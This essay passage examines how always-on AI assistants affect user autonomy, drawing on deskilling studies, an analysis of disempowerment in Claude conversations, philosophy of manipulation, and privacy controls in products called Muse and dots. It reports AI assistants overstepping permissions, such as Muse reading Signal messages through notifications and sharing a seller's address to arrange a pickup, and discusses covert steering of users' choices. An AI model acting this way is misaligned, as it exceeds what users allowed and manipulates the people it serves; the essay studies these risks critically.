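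This study is very small, and people always heard the disclosure halfway through, so tiredness or practice might explain the lower ratings. The study also doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensor data and instructions to use it, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which may have been more persuasive whatever the person was feeling. Still, owners of always-on assistants are likely to have the problem the participant described. They may know that their watch shares their heart rate without knowing which of the assistant's sentences it affected.

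### Choices and judgements

An assistant's effect on personal choices is harder to measure, because there is no correct restaurant to compare the woman's choice with. The closest evidence comes from judgements that do have a right answer.

In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They did so 33% of the time when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched. They almost certainly knew they were making these changes, since they were asked each time whether they wanted to. But working with the algorithm also increased people's own bias, which is much harder for them to notice.

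*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports a similar effect in a simulated medical task. People who had classified tissue samples with biased recommendations from an AI went on to make the same type of error after the recommendations stopped.

An assistant that recommends restaurants could change its owner's tastes without anyone being able to call the result an error. Suppose it slightly overestimates how much she likes Italian food. She accepts some of its suggestions because they are convenient, and it records these choices as evidence that she likes Italian food. After a year, its prediction is more accurate, partly because its suggestions have made her like Italian food more, though she would probably say her tastes hadn't changed.

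Neither experiment involved personalised recommendations of this kind, and in both, the AI gave advice when people were already making a decision. An always-on assistant may suggest a dinner before its owner has thought about what to eat. She then has no idea of her own to compare with the suggestion, which probably makes its influence harder to notice.

### Doctors who worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can watch the live video and draw a box around anything suspicious. This help is unrequested, because the doctor doesn't ask about each growth. Doctors who use it could get into the habit of looking less carefully.

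Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises the results. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

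The doctors would have had great difficulty noticing this decline, partly because they couldn't see the adenomas they missed. In the second period, each performed about 34 procedures without AI on average. A doctor would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients at the old rate, and in seven or eight at the new rate. A drop of about two patients over three months could easily be due to chance.

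But the study doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could be responsible. They still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between the procedures, but they could adjust only for differences that were recorded.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

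| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it appears. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so they don't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven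 did only 14 to 25 procedures in the final phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out another difference. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients when they examined others without it. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such a system, and a habit of looking around less could presumably reverse.

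Two other studies are more encouraging, though neither is conclusive. Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection didn't decline over three years after AI was introduced, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over that long anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality than doctors trained without it, but it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

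An always-on assistant is more like the Polish case than the Norwegian one, because its owner normally keeps using it. The woman with the spreadsheets might recover her ability to spot mistakes within weeks of giving up her assistant, but that wouldn't help her if it were unavailable for a single afternoon.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show how AI can affect people under chosen conditions, but not how often these effects occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for signs of these effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used software that analyses conversations without showing them to the researchers.

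Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. A sailor who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

The software rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in one of three ways. An AI might distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an elaborate theory that others are persecuting them. It might make moral judgements for them, such as declaring a partner "toxic". It might also take over actions that express their values. In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before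 replying, and they seemed to send the messages with few or no changes.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, where an always-on assistant might well offer advice. The cases probably cluster in a small number of vulnerable people, so an average user who had 20 conversations a day, or a thousand in 50 days, would not necessarily have a severe one every couple of months.

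Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They knew they were using the AI's words when they sent the messages, but realised only afterwards that the words didn't represent them.

The ratings suggest a risk for any assistant that learns from its user's approval. People give a thumbs-up at the time, but they may express regret only days later, in another conversation, or never. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that predicts which responses people will like and helps to train chatbots. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score.

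Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain because the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. In the romantic conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say. An assistant that offered scripts unasked might reach people who would never have requested one, or it might only annoy them.

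### Years of advice from one assistant

None of these studies followed people who received advice for years from one assistant that knew them well. The longest experiment on opinions lasted eight weeks and covered one policy. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time, but they suggest that small distortions may compound, because people who act on a false belief end up in situations that the belief helped to create.

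Whether small effects add up depends mostly on how fast they fade. Suppose covert advice really moves someone by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks. If none of the effect faded, three years of advice would move them by about 0.66, nearly twice as far as the open conversation did. But if only 40% of any shift survived each month, as in the experiment on political conversations, the total would level off at about 0.04. We can't tell from an eight-week experiment whether years of such advice would change someone's opinions substantially or hardly at all.

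It is also unclear how much more persuasive an assistant becomes by knowing its user. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 debated better than people when it had demographic information about its opponent. They also cite large studies in which tailored messages worked little better than good general ones. Those tests used far less information than an assistant could collect in three years. Its records would show which arguments had worked on its user before and when she was too tired to object.

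A better study would record people's opinions at the start, since they may misremember them later. It would then randomly switch off advice on one subject for each person, such as news or food, and compare the results after a year or more. Participants would also need to do some tasks without the assistant, because they may not notice their own skills declining. Ideally, some participants would never have had an assistant, though such people will be harder to find each year.

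## When does advice undermine a person's autonomy?

Whether an unnoticed change wrongs someone depends partly on how the assistant caused it. In another example from O'Neill and colleagues, Flora is in a restaurant with friends who are discussing climate change and animal welfare. She can order locally sourced roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon or vegan quinoa. She cares about animals and the environment, but she doesn't know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce.

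Suppose that Flora has an always-on assistant, and that she orders the quinoa in all four of these versions of the lunch:

1. Flora asks what to order. The assistant answers "the quinoa" and gives no reason.
2. Flora doesn't ask, but a message tells her that the chicken is probably factory-farmed and that the quinoa is the only dish without animal products.
3. The menu is on Flora's phone. The assistant moves the quinoa to the top and the beef to the bottom without telling her.
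4. The assistant reorders the menu in exactly the same way, but Flora told it in January to put meat last whenever she eats out.

### Four accounts of autonomy

Everyone's decisions have causes they didn't choose, so a theory of autonomy has to explain why only some influences undermine self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they don't agree on why.

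Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. One addict may wish that their craving for a drug didn't move them, while another with an equally strong craving has no objection to it. On a strict version of this account, only the first addict fails to govern themselves, because only the first acts on a motive they reject. An advisor would therefore respect its user's autonomy if the user, on reflection, endorsed the way it influenced them.

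But an advisor that stays with someone for years might itself produce the endorsement. Gerald Dworkin's early work tried to exclude such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains that, on his early view, people who identify with their motives still lack autonomy if other people's influence was decisive in making them do so. John Christman's test is whether someone would reject a desire after reflecting on how they acquired it. A woman whose assistant had given her a taste for Italian food might pass this test easily. She would be less likely to pass if she learned that the restaurants had paid for the suggestions.

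Other philosophers make autonomy depend on reasons. In one version, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of the reasons they actually have. In another, they must be able to examine and change their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires, though some of those beliefs may be false. O'Neill and colleagues imagine that Flora wrongly believes the local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than the imported salmon. She could reason well from that belief and order the beef. An advisor that corrected her mistake would give her a reason she had missed, while one that only steered her towards the salmon would not.

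Relational accounts add that a person's autonomy depends on how other people treat them. To form their own point of view, people need some self-respect and some trust in their own judgement, and others can prevent them from developing either. On this view, even accurate advice could undermine autonomy if it taught people to doubt every decision they made alone. Harari and Amir found that unrequested help can make people question their competence, which is weak evidence that this might happen.

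In *Republicanism* (1997), a theory of political freedom, Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kindly master may do as they please all day, but only because the master lets them. By the same reasoning, an assistant could give excellent advice for years and still leave its user unfree if its maker could change the advice at will and the user couldn't stop it. People can remain free despite interference if they control it. In Pettit's example, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and asks them to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over immediately, they are interfering, but on terms the drinker set.

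### Nudges, hypernudges and manipulation

The reordered menu is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that alters choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, recommend nudges such as enrolling employees in a pension by default and putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. They argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so its designers can't avoid influencing people and may as well do so for the better. Menus also have to list dishes in some order. The restaurant chose the original order, perhaps to sell more beef, so the menu would have influenced Flora even if her assistant had done nothing.

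However, a cafeteria has one layout for everybody. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that is personalised and continuously updated using data about the individual. Flora's assistant might learn that she picks the first dish with a photograph when she is tired, and rearrange tonight's menu accordingly. If she scrolls past the quinoa, it can try something else tomorrow. This would be harder for her to detect than a cafeteria's layout, because she would have to compare phones with a friend to discover that her menu was different.

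*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected them. Persuasion and coercion are usually overt. A persuader offers reasons the other person can evaluate, and a coercer leaves them only one reasonable option.

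Deception is one form of manipulation on this definition, but a manipulator can also exploit a person's moment of weakness by telling them the truth. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or like a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. An always-on assistant with access to someone's messages and sleep data could have far more information of this kind.

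Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels are visible and encourage reflection. They call the cafeteria layout "plausibly manipulative", since it is meant to influence people without their awareness and takes advantage of a bias. They add that the layout may still be justified if it does enough good.

The requirement of intention is hard to apply to software. Suppose nobody told Flora's assistant to reorder menus, but it learned to do so because she accepted more of its suggestions when it did. Nobody set out to exploit her habits, so the definition might not apply, even though she would be no better off than if an engineer had planned it. A reasonable fix would be to count the influence as intentional once the company can see it in its data and chooses to leave it in place.

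Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology costs people autonomy. This is a fair point about some accounts, because it would take an experiment to find out whether people with rearranged menus make choices they would disown. But on Pettit's account, Flora's freedom depends on what the assistant's maker could do to her menu without her being able to stop it, and studying what she chooses for lunch would not settle that.

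### Does influence have to be hidden to be wrong?

Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they consider it when they decide. If so, telling people about a nudge should allow them to correct for it.

Experiments suggest that telling people about a nudge often doesn't stop it from influencing them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer, which still influenced people's choices when they were told about it, either before choosing or afterwards with a chance to revise. In *Nudging Healthy Food Choices* (2016), Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder moved healthier snacks to the checkout in shops at Dutch railway stations. Sales of those snacks rose both in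 a shop that did this without explanation and in one that put up a sign explaining it, though many travellers may not have read the sign.

People may have understood the nudge and been happy to go along with it, which would make it harmless on Frankfurt's account. Or they may have understood it but been unable to correct for it. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) provides some support for the second interpretation. In its experiments, disclosure did not remove the influence of default options, but having people spell out their own preferences weakened it. If everyone had knowingly accepted a default that suited them, thinking about their preferences should have made little difference.

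Influence can be wrong even when nobody hides it. Suppose Flora's assistant openly sent her a photograph of a calf every time she looked at a steak. She might order the quinoa just to make the photographs stop. For Susser and colleagues, an open guilt trip like this is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure short of coercion, and could say that it succeeded. Either way, she would be giving in rather than deciding. Disclosing such influence doesn't give people a reason to act on it, though secrecy makes it worse because they can't object to something they can't detect.

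### Comparing the four lunches

The table applies the four accounts to Flora's lunch:

| | Endorsement | Reasons | Self-trust | Unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, no reason given | Good, since she chose to ask | Poor, since she can't tell why | Fine occasionally, doubtful at every meal | Good if she can easily ignore it or ask elsewhere |
| Unrequested, with reasons | Good if she is glad of such messages | Best, since she can weigh the facts | Depends on the wording | Good if she can switch the messages off |
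| Silent reordering | Unknown, since nobody asked her | Poor, since a dish's position is no reason to eat it | Poor, since it treats her as someone to steer | Poor, even if the order is a good one |
| Reordering she had asked for | Good while she still agrees with January's instruction | Good if her reasons from January still apply | Good, since it carries out her own plan | Good if she can cancel it |

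Whether Flora asked for advice matters less than one might expect. On accounts based on reasons, the message she didn't request is better for her autonomy than the answer she requested, because the message gives her something to think about. Making an assistant wait for questions would spare users some annoyance, but it wouldn't necessarily do much for their autonomy.

The one good defence of the silent reordering is that, if the restaurant had put the beef first to sell more of it, the assistant might only be cancelling out that nudge. Susser and colleagues care about whether a nudge exploits a weakness or helps to correct it, so this would count in the assistant's favour. But an alphabetical menu would also cancel the restaurant's nudge without adding a new one, and an assistant that reordered the menu silently would still only be guessing that Flora agreed.

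The two reordered menus look identical and differ only in what Flora said in January, so you can't tell from a screenshot whether an assistant respects its user's autonomy. Some philosophers think that long-term plans represent a person's point of view better than passing desires do, which supports treating the instruction as hers even on a day when she wants beef. Like other standing consent, it would lose authority if she changed her mind and forgot she had given it. A line at the top of the menu saying "Meat last, as you asked in January" would solve most of this problem with almost no downside.

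### Advice based on the user's own values

Some philosophers argue that constant advice could make people more autonomous. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, propose software that would monitor what affects people's moral decisions, make them aware of their biases, and advise them according to their own values. It would need to be always on, because it would also have to detect when its user is in no state to decide.

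Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes an example in which software warns a tired user that their current judgement may not fit their more lasting principles, because lack of sleep and high testosterone may make people more likely to favour whatever produces the greatest overall benefit. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, suggest adding sensors in clothes or contact lenses. If low blood sugar made someone more likely to be aggressive, for instance, the advisor could suggest postponing a difficult conversation.

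A warning that tiredness may be affecting a user's judgement could be very useful before they send a furious email. But it assumes that the judgement they would make when rested is the one that should count, and someone might feel that exhaustion had made them honest. Klincewicz adds that maximising overall benefit is sometimes right, in which case a warning against it would mislead the user. On Frankfurt's account, people should decide for themselves which of their moods to distrust.

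Savulescu and Maslen's software would first ask its user to assign a weight from 0 to 1 to each value on a list that includes not harming others, fairness, legality, family and protecting the environment. It would then rate each possible action against each value, from −1 (fully compromises it) to 1 (fully upholds it). The simplest way to combine the ratings with the weights would be to multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results.

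In the example of Flora's visit to her grandmother, suppose she gives a weight of 1 to not harming others, including animals, and 0.5 to family. Eating the chicken scores −0.6 on avoiding harm and 1 on family (these ratings are invented), for a weighted total of −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. Refusing it scores 0.6 and −1, for a total of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the software would advise her to refuse. If she had given family a weight of 0.7, the totals would be reversed and it would advise her to eat the chicken. Hardly anyone could say whether family matters to them 0.5 or 0.7 times as much as avoiding harm, so advice in close cases may depend on weights that don't reflect any real conviction.

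Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor could avoid some of this false precision by asking its user about particular situations and working out rules from the answers. It could also rank the options by how well they fit those rules, instead of giving only the best one. Giubilini and Savulescu base it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", which knows all the facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor would start from each user's principles, so its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

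Their argument that such advice increases autonomy can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. People are more autonomous when their judgements and actions fit the values they hold.
2. They often fall short because they lack information or time, apply their principles inconsistently, or give in to temptation.
3. An advisor that started from their values could supply the missing information, point out inconsistencies and warn them about their state of mind.
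4. They would choose the values and could always reject the advice.
5. The advisor would therefore make them more autonomous.

The argument works well for simple cases. In one of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples, someone wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. Telling them which bin to use helps them do what they already wanted and doesn't seem to reduce their autonomy.

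The fourth step is weaker than it looks, partly because users wouldn't choose all the principles that guide the advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to build in "moral filters" so that the advisor never recommends, say, killing or stealing. This is sensible, but the reason for it is to protect other people, not the user's autonomy. They also hope the advisor could help people develop more objective moral codes and ideally become a "persuader". Once it tries to change someone's values, its advice can no longer be justified on the grounds that it only applies them.

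The argument also doesn't show that the advice would make anyone a better person. Klincewicz imagines John, whose prejudice against Chinese people keeps him from reporting a police officer who verbally abused a Chinese person. If the advisor told John that fairness required a report, he would probably decide that fairness didn't apply to "them". Klincewicz would prefer software that uses moral theories to argue with users, and he expects it to succeed partly because people sometimes trust machines too much. John might improve as a result, but a designer who secretly relied on that excessive trust would be exploiting a weakness in John's decision-making, which is how Susser and colleagues define manipulation.

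### Acting without understanding why

O'Neill and colleagues object that people may follow the software's advice without adequate reasons of their own. Suppose the best thing Flora can do at her grandmother's table is eat the chicken, but she eats it only because her assistant recommends it, without recognising that she should appreciate her grandmother's effort. The philosopher Philip Nickel holds that a moral action has to come from understanding why morality requires it, so hers might not count as one. She would also be no better prepared to decide what to do at the next lunch.

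An assistant might respect a person's autonomy better by giving reasons for its advice. O'Neill and colleagues doubted that it could give them, because its calculations would probably be too complex to translate into human concepts. Language models now generate fluent explanations of their advice, but these may not describe the process that produced it.

This may not matter for Flora's understanding. If the assistant points out that her grandmother spent the morning cooking for her, she can see for herself that this is a reason to eat, however the software produced the advice. An inaccurate explanation is a bigger problem when she wants to know whether someone else's interests influenced the advice. A company could have the assistant recommend a sponsored dish and then find a respectable reason for it.

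### Is moral struggle worth keeping?

If advice makes it easy to do the right thing, people may miss out on the guilt, doubt and inner conflict through which they grow morally. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Frank (2019) examines a version of this worry by imagining a "moral Shangri-La" where shops put sustainable food at eye level. If someone starts writing a gossipy email, sensors in the keyboard detect stress, and the computer releases a faint smell of apple pie and suggests a yoga break.

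Frank considers several ways struggle might contribute to moral progress. Guilt about cancelling on a friend can make someone think about friendship more generally. Nurses distressed because their hospital prevents them from doing what is right sometimes become whistleblowers. Inner conflict can also lead people to invent new responses to injustice, and it may stop them from assuming things are already as good as they can be.

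But Frank concludes that people can make moral progress without struggle. A doctor whose computer reminds them of small matters, such as greeting patients warmly, has more attention left for deciding whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. Behaving well in one area can also draw attention to similar cases that people had overlooked. Frank suggests that recognition of the rights of gay, lesbian and bisexual people in the United States gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people.

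This is a good answer to the claim that society needs moral struggle, but it leaves open whether individuals do. Frank says that struggle may have some other value. Frank also assumes that the technology gets morality right, but any real advisor will sometimes get it wrong. If Flora's assistant gives her bad advice, her unease may be the only sign that something is wrong. People who had stopped paying attention to such feelings would be easier to mislead.

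Struggle may keep some of its value if people choose the help themselves. Frank considers the Kant-inspired objection that an action has no moral worth if it was prompted by technology rather than duty. One possible reply is that people could choose to live with such technology because they take their duties seriously. Flora's instruction about menus fits this reply. She may have thought hard about meat in January, and there is little reason to make her do so again at every lunch.

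Constant advice may also make people less demanding of themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who wants to do as much good as possible and whose advisor recommends giving half of their income to charity. That person might give a third instead, or conclude that their principles were too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this as a way of bringing principles and judgements into balance. O'Neill and colleagues worry that people whose advisor points out their failings too often will simply lower their standards, when they might have kept high ones if they were free to fall short. Such a change could be thoughtful revision or giving up, and giving up seems more likely if the change follows the 40th reminder rather than a new argument.

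### Values that change

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that people's values vary with time and context, so the early proposals are wrong to treat them as fairly fixed. Even a single experience, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can shift them. Users could update their settings, but they might not notice that their values had changed and could follow outdated advice in the meantime. They add that people are never free of bias, so there is no moment when users could enter their "true" values. Liu and colleagues also think some of this variation is useful because it helps people respond to new situations. An advisor that corrected every inconsistency would take that flexibility away.

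In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) accept much of this criticism. They propose a language model, called iSAGE, that would learn from the user's writing, conversations and behaviour and keep up with changes in their values. It could tell users what someone with their past choices would probably do now, why, and how confident it was. Users could reject its description of them, and might learn something from the disagreement.

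In one example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has a new job with long hours and a lot of travel. The assistant iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she visits her parents less often. It suggests video calls before her trips and tells her that over the past year family seems to have become less important to her than her career.

However, Alex's calendar can't show whether her values have changed or whether she is failing to live up to them. If the advisor wrongly assumes that they have changed, it may help her become someone she never wanted to be, and if it wrongly assumes that they haven't, it will keep reminding her of an ideal she has given up. Only Alex can settle this, so the advisor should ask her. As in the example of Italian food, it should also be careful about learning from choices it helped to cause. Giubilini and colleagues mention related dangers, including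 self-fulfilling predictions and users who become unsure of their ability to describe themselves. They haven't built or tested iSAGE, so nobody yet knows how well it would follow anyone's values.

### Deference

Even good advice may discourage people from thinking. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish between learning from an authority and learning by inspiration. For example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or point to the window so that she sees it for herself. She learns this either way, but her knowledge depends on Rahij being reliable only if he tells her.

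Landes and colleagues think the difference between understanding advice and only following it matters more in ethics than it does for weather forecasts. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can recognise what is wrong with a new one, but someone who has only followed instructions won't know what to do when the instructions don't cover a case. Landes and colleagues argue that Savulescu's designs encourage deference, because users may feel that they finished their moral work when they entered their values. They prefer "Socratic" software, which might ask why someone would choose the vegan pizza over the steak instead of telling them to order the pizza.

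An assistant's wording alone doesn't determine which kind of advisor it is. "Are you sure you want the steak?" is a question, but most people would hear an instruction. A plain statement can inspire if the user treats it as a claim to examine. Landes and colleagues recognise that users have to take the advisor seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they only look for the approved answer. Liu and colleagues point out that users can reject advice, ignore it or ask somebody else, so deference isn't inevitable.

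A Socratic assistant that was always on would be exhausting. Few people want to justify routine choices like which pizza to order, and those who tired of the questions would probably switch it off or give whatever answer ended the conversation. O'Neill and colleagues say that deferring to another person may be acceptable in some circumstances, such as when little is at stake or when the advice only concerns how to put shared values into practice. They aren't sure that this extends to software, which people can't hold responsible as they would a person. Still, these exceptions suggest that an assistant could reasonably just tell users which bin takes a cup, and save its questions for decisions like whether to become a vegetarian or move away from their parents.

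### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. To fall under the ban, the technique must also aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

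The Act's second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires significant harm, but the influence doesn't have to be hidden. An assistant that openly pressured someone with dementia into buying expensive insurance could fall under this ban.

A third ban could affect Savulescu and Maslen's monitor. The Act bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so an employer's moral advisor might be allowed to warn staff that they were tired, but not that they were angry.

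Flora's lunch is probably legal in all four versions. The answer she requested and the message with reasons are open attempts to inform her, though a false claim about the chicken could count as a deceptive technique. The silently reordered menu comes closest to breaking the first ban. She can see the dishes, so the technique probably isn't subliminal, but a regulator might call it manipulative. Even then, eating quinoa does her no significant harm. The result could be different if an assistant used the same technique to steer someone with a severe allergy towards a dangerous dish, or someone in debt towards a ruinous loan. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, which may matter for an assistant that makes many small changes.

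The reordering Flora asked for is the hardest to bring under the ban, because she made an informed decision about it in January. Her decision would protect only the change she asked for, which was to put meat last. If the assistant also moved a sponsor's dish to the top, the law should treat that change like any other silent reordering.

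## Can users keep control of an assistant that acts first?

Even Flora's simple instruction to put meat last can go wrong in two ways. Her assistant might mistake a vegetarian sausage for meat and move it to the bottom of the menu, or it might follow the instruction correctly but also move a sponsor's dish to the top. Users therefore need protection both from an assistant that misunderstands them and from one that serves someone else, and a setting that helps with one problem may do nothing about the other.

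### The effort of checking

London and colleagues argue that an assistant is worth having only if it takes less effort than managing without it. Users save little effort if they check everything it does, but if they check nothing, they may not discover that it has misjudged something socially delicate. For example, a literal summary of Ann's appointment would miss her agreement to see a dietitian.

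The assistant would probably record the eye specialist Ann will need if her sugar is high, because the doctor mentioned one, but it would probably miss the dietitian, whom nobody mentioned that day. A human companion who had missed the earlier visits would probably realise that Ann and her doctor were referring to an earlier visit, and could ask what Ann had agreed to.

The assistant could also ask questions, but if it asked about every ambiguous remark, Ann might as well take her own notes. If it asked only when it suspected a mistake, it would probably miss this one, since software that doesn't detect a promise is unlikely to detect that it has overlooked one. A recording would let Ann pause and replay the conversation, but she would have to know that something was missing and then concentrate on the whole appointment again. Warning her about the assistant's weaknesses wouldn't help much,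 because she would have to listen for remarks it might misunderstand while her doctor was telling her she might have diabetes.

London and colleagues suggest leaving such tasks to users until assistants are very reliable, especially when mistakes would be dangerous. But they say it is unclear how users would limit a proactive assistant to the tasks it does well, since it chooses many of its tasks itself.

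Greater reliability also makes checking more tedious. If Ann makes two commitments a week and her assistant misses one in 100, she would have to check for nearly a year, on average, to find a mistake. Few people would keep that up. Sometimes someone else could check for her. The clinic, for example, could look over the list of what she had agreed to, which would take a minute and wouldn't depend on her memory. She might not mind sharing the list, since the doctor was there for the conversation. The dilemma is also much milder when results are easy to check, such as whether a $300 refund has reached a bank account.

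### What the controls in Muse and dots can prevent

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control". OpenAI made the same claim about earlier products. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines that claim and warns that the data such tools collect could become a target for exploitation. Meta similarly promises that users decide how much access Muse gets. Both companies offer several controls that protect against different things.

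Users can keep an assistant out of an account by not connecting the app, but the list of connected apps may not show everything the assistant can read. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She didn't remember giving it access to other apps. Reuters investigated with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026), Muse could read messages on Android phones from their notifications, without breaking Signal's encryption. The same requests failed on an iPhone, so a phone's operating system may sometimes protect people better than the assistant's own settings.

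Meta and its employee disagree about whether users had agreed to this. One of her colleagues found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Meta replied that users must opt in, and that employees test versions that differ from the public one. Even if Meta is right, someone who lets an assistant read their notifications may not realise that these include messages from their sister.

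Approval requests let users stop a particular action before it happens. Meta says Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that each purchase in the UK needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Ortiz reports that Plus subscribers in the US can now use ChatGPT's Wallet, which also requires approval for purchases. Users of dots can define what the assistant may do alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "Custom Rules" for setting preferences.

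These requests protect people only if the software makes them at the right point. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared the man's address and arranged a pickup without him realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it wasn't clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones he had already given. If he had given them, the problem is harder to fix, because people can agree to let an assistant "handle the sale" without realising that it might send a stranger to their home.

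An activity record helps people find out what happened. Meta promises an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and dots have a new activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect background work. A user who happened to look in time could have cancelled the pickup. Afterwards, the user could have learned from the record why a stranger had come, but the buyer would still have known the address.

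Users can also tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, such as an ex-partner's birthday, which should stop it from bringing them up. However, users have to know what Muse has learned before they can ask it to forget, and forgetting doesn't undo anything it has already done with the information. Meta also doesn't say in its announcement whether Muse forgets the conclusions it drew from a deleted fact.

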